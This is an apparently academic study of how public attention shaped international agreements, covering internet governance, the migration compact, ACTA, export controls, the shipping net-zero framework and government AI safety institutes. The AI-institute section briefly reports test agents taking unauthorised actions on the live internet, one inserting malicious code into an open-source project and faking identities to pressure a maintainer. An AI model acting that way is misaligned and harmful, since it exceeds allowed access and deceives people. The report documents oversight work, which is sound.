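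Negotiators reached a deal in Tunis in November 2005, on the eve of the second session. ICANN stayed as it was. Governments created an annual Internet Governance Forum, which could discuss any issue but had no power to make decisions, and promised "enhanced cooperation" without defining it. In paragraph 55 of their text, the Tunis Agenda, they acknowledged that the existing arrangements had worked effectively, while paragraph 35 reserved internet-related public policy for governments. Both sides could claim to have won, and they cited the two paragraphs against each other for years. On the outcome scale, ICANN's arrangements were kept.

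### How a telephone treaty became a public fight

The International Telecommunication Regulations of 1988 were written for state telephone monopolies. The operator in the country where a call began paid the operator where it ended, often at rates far above cost. People in rich countries made more of the calls, so the system subsidized poorer ones. The regulations did not mention the internet, and according to Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WATTC-88)*, people who followed internet governance took notice of them only in 2012.

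One clause let operators make "special arrangements" outside the treaty, and the international links on which the internet grew relied on that clause. The United States opted out of the payment system in 1997 and many countries followed. Calls then began to move onto the internet, and developing countries lost revenue.

By the time governments agreed to revise the regulations in Dubai in December 2012, a lot of money was at stake. Europe's large telephone companies wanted firms that send data, such as video services, to pay the networks that deliver it. In *WCIT-2012*, Horten (2012) blames their proposal for provoking the conflict. Several governments wanted more control over the internet for reasons that had little to do with revenue.

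The ITU showed the proposals only to its members, and this secrecy helped its opponents. In June two researchers at an American university opened a website for leaked drafts, which attracted eager readers who might have ignored them had they been public. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, published a paper titled *ITU Move to Expand Powers Threatens the Internet*. Google ran a petition for a "free and open" internet. Both houses of Congress passed a resolution against government control of the internet, the House by 397 votes to 0 while the conference was under way.

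### Two weeks in Dubai

According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012), almost 1,600 delegates from 151 countries came to Dubai with 1,275 proposals. The ITU's head insisted that the conference was not about the internet, but the conference had to consider whatever its members submitted. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, describe the bargaining in detail.

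Some proposals would have defined the internet in the treaty and given each state the right to regulate its "national segment". At the end of the first week, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and five other countries announced a draft under which states could manage internet names and addresses. The United States, Britain and their allies got all mention of the internet removed from the treaty. A non-binding resolution instead called for the ITU to play an active part in the internet's development and cited paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda. Several countries unsuccessfully asked for the resolution to cite paragraph 55 as well, for balance.

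The ITU normally decides by consensus. Late one night in the second week of the 2012 World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT), the chairman asked for a "sense of the room", counted raised name plates and declared a resolution on Internet governance adopted. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected, as reported in Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote on Internet Governance Resolution* (2012).

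Consensus broke down on 13 December over a sentence in the preamble about human rights. Sudan and Cuba, both under sanctions, had sought a right for states to access foreign telecommunications. Opponents answered that human rights belong to people, not governments. The chairman and the head of the ITU tried to persuade the sponsors to drop the clause, but Iran called for a vote, the only formal one of the conference, and the clause passed. After the chairman declared the treaty approved, the American delegation said it would not sign, and Britain, Sweden and others followed.

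Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. China, Russia, Brazil and most Arab and African countries signed, while the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and most of Europe did not.

Pepper and Sharp believe the late clause on access did more to split the conference than any other dispute. This is plausible for undecided countries, because they had no time to consult their capitals, but less convincing for the United States. After unanimous votes in Congress, its delegation had little room to accept any text that seemed to bring the internet under the ITU, and the resolution had already done so in a small way.

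Those who refused to sign the treaty had won most of what they argued for. The treaty set no rules for internet names, addresses or payments, kept the clause on special arrangements and stated that it did not cover content. But it still contained vague articles on network security and on "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" (spam), and critics feared governments would use them to justify filtering email.

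### Two treaties and no dropped calls

The 2012 regulations took effect on 1 January 2015 among the countries that had accepted them. Signatories that had not stated a position by the end of 2017 counted as having consented. ITU's *List of Countries Parties to the Revised ITRs (Dubai, 2012)* (2018) lists 91 parties, slightly more than had signed in Dubai. The other parties to the 1988 version remained bound by it, and it also governs their relations with countries that joined both.

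Governments have accepted different versions of the treaty, which is legally untidy but has hardly mattered in practice. BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) predicted within days of the signing that the practical effect would be small. Operators had long since replaced most of the treaty's payment rules with commercial contracts, which apply whichever version a government has accepted.

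The ITU's members still disagree about whether operators use the regulations. Three successive expert groups have held sixteen meetings on the regulations since 2017. According to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), some members surveyed operators in their region and found none that used the regulations, while others found that theirs did, sometimes by citing them in contracts. Documents submitted to the group indicate that the first survey was European and the second came from the former Soviet region. Each region's survey supported the position its governments already held, as the rival seismologists' readings had in 1959.

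Competition and cheap data links hollowed out the regulations in the 1990s and 2000s, before the Dubai conference, when almost nobody was paying attention. By the time public attention ended the consensus on the treaty, it had already lost most of its function.

### The end of American oversight

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how widely the agency spied on internet traffic. The disclosures made it hard to present the United States as a neutral guardian of the network, even though the root list had no part in the spying and controlling it does not let anyone read email. In October the heads of ICANN, the regional registries and the main standards bodies met in Uruguay, warned that surveillance was undermining trust, and called for faster globalisation of the IANA work.

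On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, announced that it would give up its role. ICANN had to organise a plan that met four conditions:

- support for the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, campaigners and governments all take part
- the security and stability of the domain name system
- the needs of those who use the IANA services
- the openness of the internet

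The NTIA would reject any plan that put a government or an intergovernmental body in its place.

Officials presented this as the completion of an old policy. NTIA's *Promoting Internet Growth and Innovation Through Multistakeholder Internet Governance* (2014) explained the request to ICANN five days later. The US government had indeed promised in its 1998 policy to give up its role, but by 2000. Huston suspects that after Snowden the government stopped thinking its special role was worth the diplomatic friction. That seems the better explanation of the timing, though Dubai had also increased the friction, since American control of the root list was ITU supporters' best argument.

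The planning took two years. Protocol engineers and the address registries finished quickly because they already treated ICANN as a contractor they could replace. The domain name community had a harder problem because ICANN both made the policy on names and ran the root list. Without the Commerce Department, it would be making a contract with itself. The political scientist Milton Mueller warned that other forces would have to keep ICANN in check (quoted in CircleID, 2014).

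The solution was to put the IANA work in a separate subsidiary and to give ICANN's constituent groups the power to reject the board's budget, remove its directors and take it to binding independent review. Governments advise ICANN through a committee. The board must now give special weight to the committee's advice only if no government formally objects, so a majority cannot override the objectors, as one did in Dubai. The group that wrote these rules held 209 public meetings and produced a 335-page document. ICANN's bylaws grew from 9,000 words at the start to 36,000 by 2016.

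### Congress and the lawsuit

Republicans in Congress accused President Obama of giving away the internet. The first reactions, collected in ICANN (2014), included a demand that the contract never pass to a government. Larry Strickling, who ran the NTIA, told a sceptical congressman that "we are stepping out of a clerical function that we currently perform". Three bills to delay or block the transfer failed in 2014, but Congress used a spending law to forbid it until 30 September 2016. The NTIA had already extended ICANN's contract to that date.

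In June 2016 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to require Congress's approval for the transfer, but it died in committee. Cruz held a hearing in September, and the Republican candidate for president, Donald Trump, also came out against the transfer. Opponents tried to extend the ban in that month's budget law and failed. On 28 September the attorneys general of Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Nevada asked a federal court in Texas to stop the transfer. Companies and technical groups that had worked on the plan filed a brief opposing the request. The judge refused it after a hearing of about an hour, and the contract expired that weekend.

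The procedure favoured the transfer. Unlike the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the transfer did not need the Senate's approval. The IANA contract would expire unless someone acted, so opponents needed a new law or a court order to stop the transfer. Cruz had an audience and an opening, as the theory of political entrepreneurs requires, but he lacked widespread public discontent because few voters had an opinion about the root list. Large technology companies also supported the change. If they had joined Cruz, as manufacturers joined the banks against the Basel rules, the transfer might well have failed.

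ICANN's coordination counts as kept through all this, and the checks on it became stronger.

### From the UN review to Doha

The UN reviewed the results of its two summits in December 2025, when the Internet Governance Forum's mandate was about to expire. The General Assembly adopted a text by consensus on 17 December, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The text endorsed the multistakeholder approach and made the forum permanent. CircleID reported that no country asked for a vote, although India found the whole text too timid.

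Negotiators reached agreement partly by not trying to settle the old dispute. Developing countries complained that governments and companies in rich countries made too many of the decisions, and the last round of talks was mainly about whether the forum should have a section for governments. The compromise was a governmental dialogue in which others also take part (Global Partners Digital, 2025). The ITU gained no new authority, and a paper for its council notes that the UN text introduced no new mandates (ITU, 2026). The Internet Society, which is hardly neutral because most of its income comes from the .org registry, called the result a significant victory in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*.

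The dispute over the telephone treaty has also resumed. In January 2026 a Russian-led regional group asked for a new conference to revise the treaty, according to ITU (2026). The Internet Society opposed both this request and a revived proposal to make senders of data pay, in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). On 7 November, two days before the ITU's members met in Doha, African countries filed an amendment on how to review the treaty (CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*).

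The meeting ended on 27 November, and 158 countries signed its final documents. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what had happened to the proposals on the internet or the treaty, and it restricted the provisional texts to authorised users, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* pointed out. The ITU was still keeping such documents from the public fourteen years after Dubai.

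### Where the internet fragmented

The technical core has stayed unified, while the rules about what people may see and where companies may keep data have diverged.

| Subject | What a country risks by going its own way | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol numbers | Its equipment cannot communicate with equipment elsewhere | One shared set |
| Address blocks | Traffic goes to the wrong network or nowhere | One shared set |
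| Root list | Names fail or lead to the wrong site, but only where its list differs | One shared list, with local blocking |
| Content rules | Its users lose some sites and services | National rules differ widely |
| Data controls | Companies pay more and some withdraw | National rules differ widely |

China blocks Google, Facebook and thousands of other sites. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. In 2020, India banned TikTok, and the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States. None of these measures broke a protocol. For example, a message to a blocked site still carries a valid address, but the government stops it on the way.

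### Does defection hurt the defector?

Governments have fragmented the internet mostly where they could do so without losing their connection to it, as the usual explanation predicts. But they may have had no reason to defect on port numbers anyway, because they care about speech and data. The root list is a better test, because governments fought over it for almost twenty years. China and Russia lost that fight and still use the common list.

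Leaving the common root list does less harm, however, than engineers tend to suggest. Postel moved eight root servers to another source in 1998 and nothing broke, because problems arise only when the lists differ. In 2006 China set up top-level domains in Chinese characters that worked mainly inside the country, and its users could still reach everything else. ICANN began approving such domains for the global root list in 2010, including one for China. Concessions did as much to keep the list whole as fear of disconnection did. Russia passed a law in 2019 to build its own domain name system, which can copy the common list and leave out whatever the government dislikes.

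Leaving the root list hurts whoever leaves, but that also gives little reason to put one body rather than another in charge. A list run by the ITU would have been just as painful to leave. ICANN also benefited from lock-in, as any incumbent would have. American power kept the ITU out in 1998 and 2005. In 2012 and 2016, companies and technical bodies were mostly united behind the existing system.

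The penalty for leaving also does not protect against threats from people who want to stay. New IPv4 addresses have largely run out, so existing ones can be sold for a good price. A company that had obtained millions of them from the African regional registry sued it repeatedly when it tried to take them back, and the registry had no functioning board from 2022 until elections in September 2025. African networks stayed online, but the registry nearly failed under pressure from one of its own members.

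In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's top-level domains from the root list. The request made a technical decision highly salient, and the harm from granting it would have fallen on Russia rather than on the body making the change. ICANN refused within days, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. If the Commerce Department had still held its old power to approve changes to the list, Ukraine could have taken the request to Washington.

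## Agreements that became controversial after the text was settled

Governments were still negotiating the telephone treaty in 2012 when campaigners took it up, so it is hard to separate the effects of the public row from those of late changes to the text. In four other cases, negotiators had agreed on a text before most people heard of it. Changes in wording therefore can't explain what happened next, which makes these cases closer than most to an experiment on the effect of public attention.

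| Agreement | Negotiators agreed the text | Next approval it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Global Compact for Migration | July 2018 | Adoption conference, December 2018 |
| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement | Late 2010 | European Parliament, July 2012 |
| Wassenaar controls on intrusion software | December 2013 | National rules, including an American draft in May 2015 |
| Shipping net-zero framework | April 2025 | Adoption session, October 2025 |

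These cases are still far from a real experiment. Campaigners don't choose their targets at random, and they may pick texts that were already in trouble. Elections, new governments and foreign threats can come in the same months as the public attention. A government that accepted a text quietly may also have disliked it from the start and only later found a reason to say so.

### The Global Compact for Migration

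After the 2015 migration crisis, European Union members could not agree on asylum. Badell (2021), in *The EU, migration and contestation*, argues that they took migration to the United Nations partly because they expected a less politicised debate there. All 193 UN members agreed in September 2016 to negotiate a compact. The United States pulled out in December 2017, and the other 192 accepted the final text in July 2018.

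The compact has 34 pages and 23 objectives. Some are modest, such as collecting better data and making it cheaper for migrants to send money home. Others are more delicate, such as opening more legal routes and returning people who have no right to stay. The compact isn't legally binding, and it reaffirms each state's right to set its own migration policy. One person involved described the early EU discussions to Badell as boring, everyday multilateral work.

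The adoption conference took place five months later because Morocco wanted to host it and first had to put up a large enough building. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *An Overheated Narrative Unanswered*, nobody in charge seems to have thought the delay was dangerous. Hungary rejected the compact within days, but few governments wanted to be associated with its prime minister, Viktor Orbán.

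Austria mattered more because the other 27 EU members had chosen it to speak for them after Hungary stopped the EU from speaking with one voice that spring. Austria's government was a coalition of Chancellor Sebastian Kurz's conservatives and the far-right Freedom Party. Müller and Gebauer (2021), in *Austria and the Global Compact on Migration*, found that the Freedom Party's leaders took little interest during the negotiations because they saw the compact as a rather technical matter. By September, right-wing activists in several countries were campaigning against it online, and the party joined in. Its leader, Heinz-Christian Strache, had nearly 800,000 Facebook followers and devoted almost 80% of his foreign-policy posts to the compact. Müller and Gebauer examined 159 posts by leading party figures and found that 98 presented the compact as a threat.

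As foreign minister, Kurz had supported the negotiations on the UN's non-binding migration compact. In mid-October he said his government disagreed with 17 of the 23 objectives, and on 31 October Austria withdrew, as Wegschaider (2018) recounts in *Communication Breakdown in Austria*. In a November survey, only 9% of Austrians did not know what the compact was, a surprisingly low figure for a non-binding UN document. 49% supported the government's refusal and 29% opposed it. But the survey came after the decision, so it can't show that voters forced Kurz to withdraw. He was also under pressure from a coalition partner that competed for the same voters.

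Austria, which held the EU's rotating presidency and should have mediated between doubtful members, had just withdrawn. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Poland and Slovakia followed, as did Australia, Israel, the Dominican Republic and, in the last hours, Chile. Italy and Switzerland referred the matter to their parliaments. In Estonia, a well-known actor read the whole text aloud on national television, which calmed the argument, and Estonia stayed in.

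Belgium's government broke up over the compact. The N-VA, a Flemish nationalist party and the largest in Prime Minister Charles Michel's coalition, had supported the compact, and its leader said that the American and Hungarian withdrawals had not changed that. After Austria left, the party turned against it. Michel won a vote in parliament with help from the opposition and insisted on going to the conference in Morocco. The N-VA quit the government the day before the conference, and Michel resigned on 18 December. Global Observatory's *Global Compact for Migration* suggests that the N-VA was protecting itself from a party further to the right, Vlaams Belang, before the 2019 elections. If so, it failed, as Vlaams Belang went from 3 seats to 18 in the federal parliament and the N-VA lost 8 of its 33.

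On 10 December 2018, 164 governments adopted the Global Compact for Migration in Marrakech. The UN General Assembly endorsed it later that month by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. Nine of the EU's 28 members did not vote for it. Brazil left in January 2019 under a new president and rejoined in 2023 under his successor.

The compact's text had not changed, but the agreement had still narrowed, because it was meant to join countries of origin with destination countries, and several destination countries had dropped out. Holding the conference in July would probably have kept more of them in for a while. It would not have bound them, since a government can leave a non-binding compact at any time, as Brazil did.

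### Whether the divisions were there all along

Badell's eight interviews with EU officials and national representatives suggest that shared guidelines, a common position and patient diplomats contained the disagreement until July. By their account, the diplomats then went home, the public began paying attention, and politicians in the capitals took over.

Lena Kainz and Camille Le Coz also interviewed policymakers but question, in the Migration Policy Institute's *Three Years On, Global Compact for Migration Negotiations Illustrate Europe’s Ongoing Divisions* (2022), whether agreement broke down only in the last weeks. In their account, divisions over migration ran through the whole negotiation, and officials in some interior ministries believed that diplomats in a "UN bubble" had ignored their priorities. The compact's supporters chose to "keep it quiet and hope for the best", which left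 its opponents to do most of the talking.

There is good evidence for Kainz and Le Coz's view. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted in 2015 against distributing asylum seekers among EU members by quota, and none of them voted for the compact in 2018. Old disagreements therefore predict much of the result, even without taking Facebook into account.

The divisions don't predict everything that happened. Bulgaria pushed for stronger language on migrant children's rights during the talks, then abstained. Neither Kurz's reversal nor the N-VA's seems to reflect a long-held objection. The two accounts are compatible if the divisions determined which governments were likely to leave, and attention determined how many left and when.

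The Global Compact on Refugees, a second UN agreement, provides a rough comparison. It came out of the same 2016 summit and reached the General Assembly in the same month, but campaigners mostly ignored it. It passed by 181 votes to 2, with the United States and Hungary against. The lack of attention can't fully explain why it drew more support, however, because it builds on duties that most states had accepted decades earlier, so governments had less to fear from it.

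### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

Ten countries and the European Union negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) from 2008 to 2010, at least initially in secret, to set common rules against fake goods and online copyright infringement. In 2009 the American government refused to release documents about it, citing national security. Drafts leaked anyway, and the negotiators published an official one in April 2010, a month after the European Parliament voted 633 to 13 for more openness.

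Some leaked proposals would have encouraged internet providers to cut off customers who repeatedly infringed copyright. The final text dropped this idea, but many people still believed it was there. Critics also objected to what the text did contain, including vague rules on criminal penalties and on giving customers' identities to copyright owners.

The text then drew little public notice for more than a year while officials checked and translated it. Then the politics of the internet changed. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia and thousands of other websites went dark in protest at two American bills on online piracy, and Congress shelved both within days. When the EU and 22 of its members signed ACTA on 26 January, a large online audience had just learned that protest worked. Crowds marched in Polish cities, and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, suspended ratification on 3 February. Tens of thousands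 of people demonstrated across Europe the following weekend.

The European Commission tried to delay the process by asking the EU's highest court whether ACTA was compatible with fundamental rights. Parliament did not wait for the court's answer and rejected the agreement on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. It was the first time Parliament had used its new power to block a trade agreement. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it, so it counts as abandoned.

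Because of the delay, opponents could draw on an existing movement, and Parliament's power of consent gave them the opportunity that political entrepreneurs need. Secrecy also hurt the agreement, because members of Parliament who had no view on counterfeit goods could still object to how the negotiators had behaved. The experiments on legitimacy suggest that this kind of criticism is effective.

### Export controls on intrusion software

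In the early 2010s, researchers found spyware made by European companies on the devices of dissidents in Bahrain and elsewhere. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a small body that coordinates export controls, seemed a sensible place to respond. In December 2013 its members, then 41, agreed by consensus to control exports of the systems used to create, deliver and operate "intrusion software", and of the technology for developing it. The term meant software that gets past a device's defences undetected to take data or change how the device runs.

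The EU applied the controls at the end of 2014 with little protest. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published its own draft rule for comment, and security researchers strongly objected. To prove that a program has a dangerous flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends this to the maker, who may be in another country. Under the draft, sending that code could have required an export licence, and so could discussing it with a foreign colleague in the same office. The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because of the legal uncertainty.

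In December 2015, 125 U.S. representatives asked the White House to intervene, and in March 2016 the government said it would seek to renegotiate. Any change needed the agreement of every member country. The first attempt, in December 2016, achieved little. A year later, the member countries exempted technology that people share to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and tightened the wording on which software the controls cover. The U.S. rule based on the new text took effect in March 2022.

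This agreement counts as narrowed, and probably improved as well. Most voters never heard of the dispute, and the spyware trade that the controls targeted had few defenders. The specialists who wrote the text knew export control, but hardly any of those who objected, who knew how people find and repair software flaws, had taken part in the negotiation. The quiet negotiation had produced a mistake, which was corrected after a few thousand well-informed people paid attention to it. The seventeen months between the agreement and the American draft did not matter much, since the protest began only when a government explained in detail what it intended to enforce.

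### The shipping framework and the threat of tariffs

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the treaty on pollution from ships, including the ballast-tank rules for oil tankers. International shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, and in 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions by around 2050. Diplomats worked out much of the detail in private.

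Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, describes the agreement, which would require ships to reduce the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy they use, against two targets. The easier target rises from a 4% cut in 2028 to 30% in 2035, and the harder one from 17% to 43%. A ship that missed the easier target would pay $380 for each tonne of excess emissions, and one that missed only the harder target would pay $100. Researchers expected the payments to raise $11-12 billion a year at first, for cleaner fuels and for poorer countries.

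Saudi Arabia called for a vote on 11 April 2025 and lost it by 63 to 16. Another 25 countries abstained, including Pacific island states that had wanted a charge on all emissions. The United States had walked out of the talks during the week. The treaty requires that members have at least six months to consider an amendment before adopting it, so adoption had to wait until October.

The American government campaigned against the framework during those months. In August four cabinet members issued a statement with "defeating" the framework in its title (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). On 10 October three of them said supporters might face port fees or bans, visa restrictions, sanctions and penalties on government contracts, S&P Global reported. President Trump called the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping"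 during the session.

On 17 October the members voted by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia, while The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) says the IMO's staff suggested it. Some countries that had backed the framework in April voted for the delay. One of them, China, still supported the framework in December 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), so a vote for the delay didn't necessarily mean a change of mind about the policy.

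During 2026 the delay turned into a renegotiation. At the spring session members gained the right to submit new amendments (Marine Link's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework*, 2026). In September the text was still largely intact (Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). At a meeting in London from 30 November to 4 December, members approved a three-page outline as the basis for a new legal text, without adopting the framework or reconvening the adjourned session.

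The outline is weaker. It replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at some later date, and leaves the size of the cuts open. It also adds an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq that would let a company that missed its target invest in cleaner shipping, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Ships would have to comply from 2030, two years later than planned. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an American official had again threatened sanctions, this time on ships and cargo from supporting states.

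The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the matter at the expense of unity could complicate the later work of writing guidelines and checking fuels (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His worry is reasonable, since flag states and ports have to enforce the rules. But avoiding a vote to preserve unity also gives a determined minority a veto that the treaty does not. The members meet again in April 2027 and could adopt something that October. For now the framework counts as narrowed, though it may still be abandoned.

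### Campaigns and threats

Governments led the opposition to the shipping framework. There were no street protests, and there is little sign that voters anywhere asked their governments to oppose it. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents most of the commercial fleet, wanted a global rule, and *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on one. Under the revised theory of quiet politics, an industry this united should have done better. It lost to oil exporters, some large flag states and the world's biggest importer, whose threats made it risky for countries that had supported the framework six months earlier to vote for it.

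The United States was the first to leave the migration compact, and no other country followed for seven months. By the time Washington lobbied against the compact in December 2018, Austria and much of central Europe had already withdrawn. Domestic party competition influenced those governments more than American diplomacy did. The United States was on the losing side over ACTA, which it had helped to initiate and had signed. Public opposition can evidently defeat an agreement that a powerful state wants, though such a state can also block one that the public has barely noticed.

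The two kinds of pressure also call for different defences. Supporters of the migration compact could have published plain explanations in July, before anyone else described it, and the Estonian broadcast suggests this might have helped. A government that expects port fees on its ships already knows what the text contains, and instead needs other countries to share the cost of retaliation, or a rule that takes effect without another vote.

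## Government AI safety institutes and their international network, 2023 to 2026

Governments' agreements on how to test frontier AI are still unfinished, whereas the migration compact and the shipping framework had complete texts before most people heard of them. Specialists began work on the AI agreements in late 2023 and completed their first joint guidance document in July 2026. During that time, AI became a campaign issue in the United States, and the British institute, the American institute and the network linking them with other institutes all dropped the word "safety" from their names.

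### Widespread worry, low priority

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

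Public worry about AI has grown, but not evenly. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026 and was 53% in September, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

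Very few American voters, however, consider AI the most important issue. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose it from a list as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% put it second, while 29% chose the cost of living. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when the New York Times and Siena let voters answer in their own words in October, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. So politicians can expect a sympathetic audience when they raise the subject, but they will probably lose few votes by ignoring it.

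Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, and 72% of respondents opposed one in their own community in a poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

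People can object to a data centre's size and electricity use without having any view on how governments should test AI models. AI has therefore become politicised and locally salient while the testing agreements still get little public attention. Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, a larger share than trusted either one. But the widening gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that this could change.

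### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute.

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million, and it soon hired researchers from leading AI companies. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for its first year. Neither institute could make a company hand over a model or delay a release, so both relied on voluntary agreements, such as those the American institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Late that year the two institutes jointly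 tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release and published the results.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes launched a network in San Francisco on 21 November, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

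In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of poorer countries, but qualified their plans in each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The network had no secretariat, and its members had no legal or financial obligations to each other. By Downs and colleagues' standard it was a shallow agreement, so its members had little reason to leave.

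### The new names

Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The American institute's first director left the following month, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness, and takes this as a sign that a new government can easily redirect such a body.

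Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse. That autumn Adam Beaumont, former head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became its interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

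A change of government explains the American decision well, but it explains the British one less well, because Labour had been in power for seven months when it renamed the institute. Britain announced the change three days after joining the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, and ministers were also courting American technology companies. Staying close to Washington therefore seems a likely motive. However, the government said it wanted the institute to focus on crime and national security, and what the institute did next fits that explanation.

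In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It gave no reason for removing "safety", which MLex reported in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

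Economic stakes explain this better than public pressure does. By 2025 governments saw AI as a source of growth and a contest with China, and "safety" had come to suggest regulation. Public pressure is a poor explanation because no large body of voters was asking for less work on safety. When Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries in December 2025, putting safety first was the most popular feature a proposal could have.

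### Testing in Britain and the United States

The British institute continued the work the Bletchley summit had created it to do, testing models and publishing the results. In December 2025 it reported on trends across more than 30 models it had tested since 2023. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from under 9% to about 50% in two years.

The institute has also published its own mistakes. Wählisch reports that in July 2026, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. Staff had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. They discovered the problem themselves, disclosed it and set out to change their procedures. Publishing the incident took some confidence,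 because a political entrepreneur could easily attack the institute for causing the kind of accident it exists to prevent.

Since its founding, under both its old and new names, the institute's main weakness has been that it depends on companies for access to their models and can't make them act on its findings. Wählisch argues that this makes blunt criticism risky, because a company that dislikes it may cooperate less next time. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without revealing what the testers found.

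The British institute counts as "kept" on the outcome scale. It gave up some subjects, but bias was never central to its work, and it has continued its core function of testing models for dangerous capabilities. It could arguably be rated "strengthened", since it now publishes much more than it did in 2024, but it has no more power to act on a dangerous model than it had then.

The American record is harder to judge. CAISI kept testing American models after June 2025, and that September OpenAI credited it with finding two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The British institute had also tested safeguards for OpenAI. CAISI also began publishing evaluations of Chinese models, starting with DeepSeek's, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The measurements may well be sound, but they served to promote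 American technology, which was not part of the institute's original mission.

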